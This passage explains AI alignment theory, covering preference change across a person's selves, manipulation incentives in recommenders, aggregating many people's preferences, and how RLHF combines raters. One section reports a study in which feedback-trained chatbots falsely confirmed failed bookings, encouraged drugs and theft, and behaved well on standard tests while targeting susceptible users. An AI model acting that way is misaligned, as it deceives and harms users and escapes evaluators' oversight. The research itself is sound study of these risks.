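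It is not enough for a person to approve of a preference change both before and after it happens. Pettigrew imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting a child, they would value the two lives at 12 and 8 respectively. They prefer parenthood at both times, but adopting leaves them with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120.

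Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, in which the current self decides for all of them. Each possible life is worth the weighted average of the values its selves assign to it. If the self before adoption gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood is worth 99 and remaining childless is worth 120, so the person should not adopt.

The result depends on how much weight each self gets. Pettigrew argues that people owe some weight to their other selves, and perhaps more to past selves whose sacrifices benefited them, but leaves much of the choice to the individual. Many people have never made that choice, so a machine may have no weights to discover. In the reading example, reshaping wins if the reader's initial self has less than about 21 percent of the weight. Weighting each day's self equally gives her initial self 20 percent, because she has her old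 tastes on two of the ten days.

A machine that can shape tastes can also create a self whose enthusiasm outweighs everyone else's objections. If the reader came to value cheap articles at more than 24 a day, reshaping her tastes would score higher even with three-quarters of the weight on her initial self. Pettigrew accepts a similar conclusion about people in another example, where a government could legitimately nudge someone who prefers to remain childless towards adopting because they would value parenthood so highly afterwards. The conclusion is harder to accept when the machine can choose which future self to create.

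Even with fixed weights, the answer can depend on how much detail one uses to describe the outcomes. In one of Pettigrew's calculations, adopting a child is worth 2 and not adopting is worth 1 if the description omits whether the child is an introvert, but adopting is worth 0 if the description includes it. Pettigrew's solution is to include everything that any of the selves cares about, which would require a machine to know a lot about people who do not yet exist.

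The **no influence** rule requires that the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the machine. It rules out manipulation, but also much of what teachers and therapists do. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues therefore propose allowing influence when every self the person could become considers the machine's policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the machine must choose one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. In Bob's case, this again leaves only inaction. In other cases the test may be too weak. If the reader's only alternative to the two plans were no articles, worth 0 to both selves, the rule would allow reshaping, because even her old self values it at 16.

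Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the model also cannot directly represent people's preferences about being influenced. This is a serious gap, because consent is much of the difference between Giang, who wants to change, and a reader whose tastes a service reshapes without the reader's consent. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a general theory of whose preferences count.

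### Evidence from recommender systems and chatbots

Russell has claimed that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to manipulate users into becoming more predictable, and that this may contribute to polarization and extremism. The mathematics supports the claim that such systems can have an incentive to change people. Studies by Carroll and co-authors in 2022 and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans in 2023 found this incentive in recommender systems with simulated users. These results do not show that a real platform has changed its users' preferences in this way. To show that, researchers would need to estimate how the same users' preferences would have developed without the platform.

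Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to win approval from its users. They started with a small language model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. It learned harmful behavior within a few rounds:

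- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded.
- When users wanted to take drugs or commit theft, it encouraged them.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot more highly.

In another experiment, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character, and it behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

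Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, and describe the task about trying something harmful as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give such feedback. Most of the behavior, however, exploits users' ignorance or what they already want. For example, someone who believes a false booking confirmation still wants the same flight. The smoking example is closest to Russell's concern, because the chatbot influences what users do and so how they later judge it. Planning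 up to ten steps ahead did not make the chatbot significantly more harmful, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The study is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots can learn to exploit users than that they will gradually change what users want.

An assistance game removes part of the machine's incentive to manipulate people. The machine treats approval as evidence about a person's preferences, θ, so it gains nothing by lying to get approval. This does not protect people if the machine can change θ and the rule for choosing among a person's earlier and later selves gives the machine credit for satisfying the new preferences.

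### Learning when preferences vary

In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied in July 2026, the human may have a different preference in each round. They measure success by "assistance regret", which compares the players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each action. Over T rounds, the regret is

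α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward the players earned).

The paper's guarantee of about 63 percent corresponds to α = 1 − 1/e.

A simple case shows where this fraction comes from. Suppose a person has k buttons, and the assistant must assign a meal to each. Every day the person presses the button for the meal they like best. If the assistant chooses the meals one at a time, always adding the most useful one, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible set. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37 percent. The paper's algorithms use a different method but guarantee the same fraction.

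Finding the best set of meals is a maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses k sets that together cover as many items as possible. Guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this result to derive the matching limit for assistance games.

Preferences may change in any way from round to round, but only if their sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also considers an opponent who chooses each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. In its example, the human has N − 1 signals for N possible preferences, where N is at least three. The players score 1 when the assistant identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. A fixed pair of policies can give every preference except the rarest its own signal, which scores at least (N − 1)/N per round on average. But the players choose their policies independently, and the opponent can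 always find a preference they will communicate successfully at most half the time. With three preferences, they therefore fall short of the best fixed pair by at least one-sixth per round on average, however long they play.

The paper states this result for the full benchmark, with α = 1. With three preferences, the example does not rule out the weaker guarantee, because 63 percent of the benchmark's minimum of two-thirds is only 42 percent. The example does rule it out with five or more preferences, where the minimum is at least four-fifths and 63 percent of that is slightly more than half.

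The opponent in this worst case chooses preferences that make the players fail, so it does not represent a manipulative machine, which would steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Such a machine could have low assistance regret, because regret in each round is calculated from the preference the person has in that round.

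## Deciding for many people at once

In the basic assistance game, the human and the machine share a single reward, so the machine never has to choose whose reward to serve. A household robot that belongs to a couple may have to choose. Even if it learned each partner's θ perfectly, that would not determine what it should do when their preferences conflict. It also needs an aggregation rule, which combines several people's preferences into one basis for action.

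### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for one such rule. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else. Suppose that each person judges policies by their expected utility, and that everyone agrees on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome. Under these assumptions, as Critch and Russell explain in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), any Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities,

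w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

with fixed weights, none of them negative.

In the geometric proof for two people, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the two people. The machine can choose between policies at random, so every point on the line segment between two available points is also available, which makes the set of points convex. The Pareto-optimal policies lie on the set's upper-right edge. Each point on that edge has a straight line through it with the whole set on one side, and the slope of this line gives the weights.

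The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. With equal weights, the robot cuts the cake in half. If Alice has more than two-thirds of the weight, she gets all of it. Both policies are Pareto-optimal, so requiring Pareto optimality prevents the robot from wasting cake but not from favoring one person.

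It also does not provide a way to compare one person's utility with another's. If Alice valued the same three outcomes at 300, 200 and 0, she would make the same choices, but a robot that weighted everyone's utilities equally would now give her the whole cake. The robot cannot tell from her behavior which scale is right. Researchers often just assume a scale, for example by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1. This treats a person choosing between two desserts as having as much at stake as a person choosing between health and agony.

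### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem fails when people have different beliefs. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green, and neither cares about the color. The robot could promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects this policy to be worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for half a cake. Critch and Russell prove that no fixed weights produce a policy that both like as much.

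A Pareto-optimal machine instead has to change the weights as it learns, multiplying each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the machine has observed. If two people start with equal weight and give rain probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, their weights become 80 and 20 if it rains, and 20 and 80 if it stays dry. If they make the same forecasts for a second day and it rains again, the weights become about 94 and 6. The calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the weights determine how much the machine favors each person's interests as well as how much it relies on their predictions.

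Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such a machine on a simulated frozen lake. One person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one move in five failed. The machine set out for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1, and the second person's expected reward fell sharply. On a lake where moves did sometimes fail, a single failure reduced the first person's weight to zero because that person had considered failure impossible, and no later observation could restore it.

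The main argument that this is fair is that both people consented, knowing the rule and each other's beliefs, and both expected to gain. But they can both expect to gain only because at least one of them is wrong. Whatever the color of the cake, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while cutting the cake in half produces 40. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each person 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from half the cake.

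Consent is most convincing when a few well-informed parties negotiate over a limited matter, as two companies might. It is weaker when a machine serves a whole population, because many people would never have agreed to the rule, and those with the least access to good information would tend to lose the most weight. A person can also end up with no weight given to any of their interests, whereas an ordinary bet has a limited stake. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a losing party may also be tempted to stop cooperating.

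### Malice, status and unequal gains

Russell lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the unsolved problems of aggregation. If 10,000 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from watching someone suffer, and the victim would lose 5,000, the equally weighted total is higher if the victim suffers. In a 1977 essay that Russell cites, Harsanyi proposed leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. He reasoned that people count one another's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require anyone to help hurt another. The sadist's other preferences still count in full. In his slides, Russell similarly proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy.

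The objection is that someone must decide which preferences are malicious, and cannot do so from the preferences alone. Many people want a murderer to suffer punishment and regard this as justice rather than malice. The machine would also have to infer motives from behavior. A person who opposes a neighbor's building plans may be spiteful, or may want to keep the sunlight in their garden. The exclusion is easy to defend when someone enjoys suffering for its own sake. In less clear cases, it lets designers dismiss a complaint by classifying it as envy, and requires them to build in a moral judgment that the machine was supposed to learn from people.

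Preferences for standing above others cause a similar difficulty. Suppose two colleagues each value a raise at 1, being ahead of the other at 3, and being behind at −5. If only one raise is available, giving it to either colleague changes the total by 1 + 3 − 5 = −1, so a machine that counts status gives it to nobody. A machine that ignores status gives it to one of them, because it counts only the gain of 1 from the raise itself. If being behind were only as bad as being ahead is good, the status terms would cancel and excluding them would make no difference.

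But people may object to falling behind for material reasons rather than out of envy. Russell expects that general-purpose AI would make finite resources such as land and human attention relatively more expensive. People bid against each other for these resources, so someone whose income stays the same while others' incomes rise may no longer be able to afford a home. A machine that gave no weight to people's concern about relative position would still need to count these material effects.

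The philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", who gains far more than anyone else from the same resources. Suppose that a machine has 100 units to divide between two people, and that each unit is worth 10 to the first person and 1 to the second. The division depends on the rule:

| Rule | First person gets | Second person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the sum of utilities | 100 | 0 |
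| Maximize the product of utilities | 50 | 50 |
| Maximize the lower of the two utilities | about 9 | about 91 |

The product rule gives the same division if one person's utilities are all multiplied by ten, so it doesn't require comparing people's utility scales, but it still needs a zero point for each person. Rejecting the first division is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, because all three divisions are Pareto-optimal, and the second and third both maximize a weighted sum in which the second person has ten times the first person's weight. The theorem gives no reason to choose those weights.

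Unequal gains also affect whether anyone would want such a machine. Russell's slides mention a "Somalia problem", which *Human Compatible* illustrates with a household robot that leaves its owner to cook their own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Few people would buy a robot that counts everyone equally, since it would often do this, but one that counts only its owner would harm other people for the owner's benefit.

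### Incentives to mislead the machine

When an assistance machine serves only one person, that person has no reason to deceive it, because both want the same thing. This changes when the machine serves several people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives an example in which two people rate a chatbot's response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. If all three report honestly, the average is 5. By reporting 0 instead, the third person can pull the average down to 4, closer to the rating they think is right.

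If the system used the median instead, the result would be 6 whether the third person reported 3 or 0. With a median, nobody can gain by lying about their rating if they only want the result to be as close as possible to their true one. This is because the median doesn't depend on how far the other ratings are from it, which also means it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that such protection is rarely available when people may have any preferences. If everyone has a best strategy that does not depend on what others do, the rule must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person choose, or select at random among rules of these kinds. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies this theorem to machines that learn from several people's demonstrations. It also shows that a person can quickly compute a demonstration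 that exaggerates their likes or dislikes and so biases a common form of inverse reinforcement learning in their favor.

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options, one each. If this voter votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to them on average. If they vote for the second option instead, it wins and is worth 0.4 to them, so they do better by lying.

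Now suppose that each person votes by taking an option for themselves, and the machine then carries out the winner. Honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 to the same voter, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of possible voter values for which lying can benefit the voter falls from one-third to one-ninth. It falls to zero if the smallest loss from acting against one's preferences is greater than the largest gain from changing what the machine does.

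That condition is hard to meet for the machines that worry Russell most, because people can gain more by influencing a more capable machine, while their own actions matter no more than before. Even when people act honestly, the machine learns too little about their preferences. In another of Fickinger and colleagues' examples, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would choose it. The paper therefore proposes that the machine reward each person only for options they have not chosen, which leads them to reveal their full ranking. Even so, the share of the best possible total that the machine can guarantee shrinks as the number of options grows.

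### How RLHF combines raters

RLHF usually pools comparisons from many raters and fits one reward function to all of them. When raters disagree, the fitting procedure also determines how their preferences are combined, even if nobody intended it to. Suppose 51 people prefer response X by 1 unit and 49 prefer response Y by 10. If each person always picks the response they prefer, X wins 51 to 49, although X is worth 51 units in total and Y is worth 490.

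With more than two responses, the rule resembles one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a separate score for each response, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted win rate in comparisons equal to its actual win rate. The reward therefore ranks responses by how often raters prefer them to a randomly chosen alternative. This favors responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. The ranking also depends on which alternatives are included, so adding many paraphrases of one answer can change the scores of the rest.

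In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell called this a problem of "hidden context", because the data do not record the differences among raters that affect their answers. They proposed learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, so that developers can see where raters disagree. The distribution does not by itself determine how to resolve the disagreement.

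Choosing the rule openly does not remove the difficulty either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods pick different winners from the same rankings. They propose that developers state which rule they use and whose feedback they collect, for example by having a jury rank each set of responses. Fitting a practical reward model can even override a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, it can rank one response above another that every rater prefers, because the same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

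### The welfare lost

As with a single person, mistakes give some information about how strongly people feel. If k measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, someone who values one response d more than another picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−kd)). In a rescaled version of the example, Y's supporters prefer Y by 1 and X's supporters prefer X by 0.1. X's supporters choose wrongly more often than Y's, so Y wins most comparisons as long as k is below about 39. When k is about 39, the two responses tie, and the comparisons look the same as if nobody cared which response they got, even though Y is much better in total.

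Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much such ambiguity can cost. They define distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that a method achieves in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

For k = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the achievable average.

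For large k, the minimum distortion is about k/2. Nash learning reaches it by choosing a mix of responses that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. RLHF has a distortion of at least about k even when training can change the model freely. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original. Under that constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, and for some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no upper limit. These worst-case results limit what RLHF can guarantee, but they don't measure how much real users lose.

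Collecting more information from each person can reduce the problem. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population, but one is not. How long a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Another approach is to give different groups different responses. If half of users want one answer and half want another, a single policy satisfies half of them on average, but a policy that responds according to each user's group can satisfy everyone. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm for groups that overlap, as when a user is both a student and a parent. With enough data, it gives every group the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. The amount of data it needs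 grows slowly with the number of groups, but is larger when groups are small.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm with people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the results. The algorithm's average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among chatbot responses on disputed subjects.

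Coffee also suits this approach because one person's cup does not affect anyone else's. Separate policies cannot settle a decision that affects everyone, such as where to build a road. Conitzer and colleagues add that if groups have their own AI systems with different goals, those systems may conflict.
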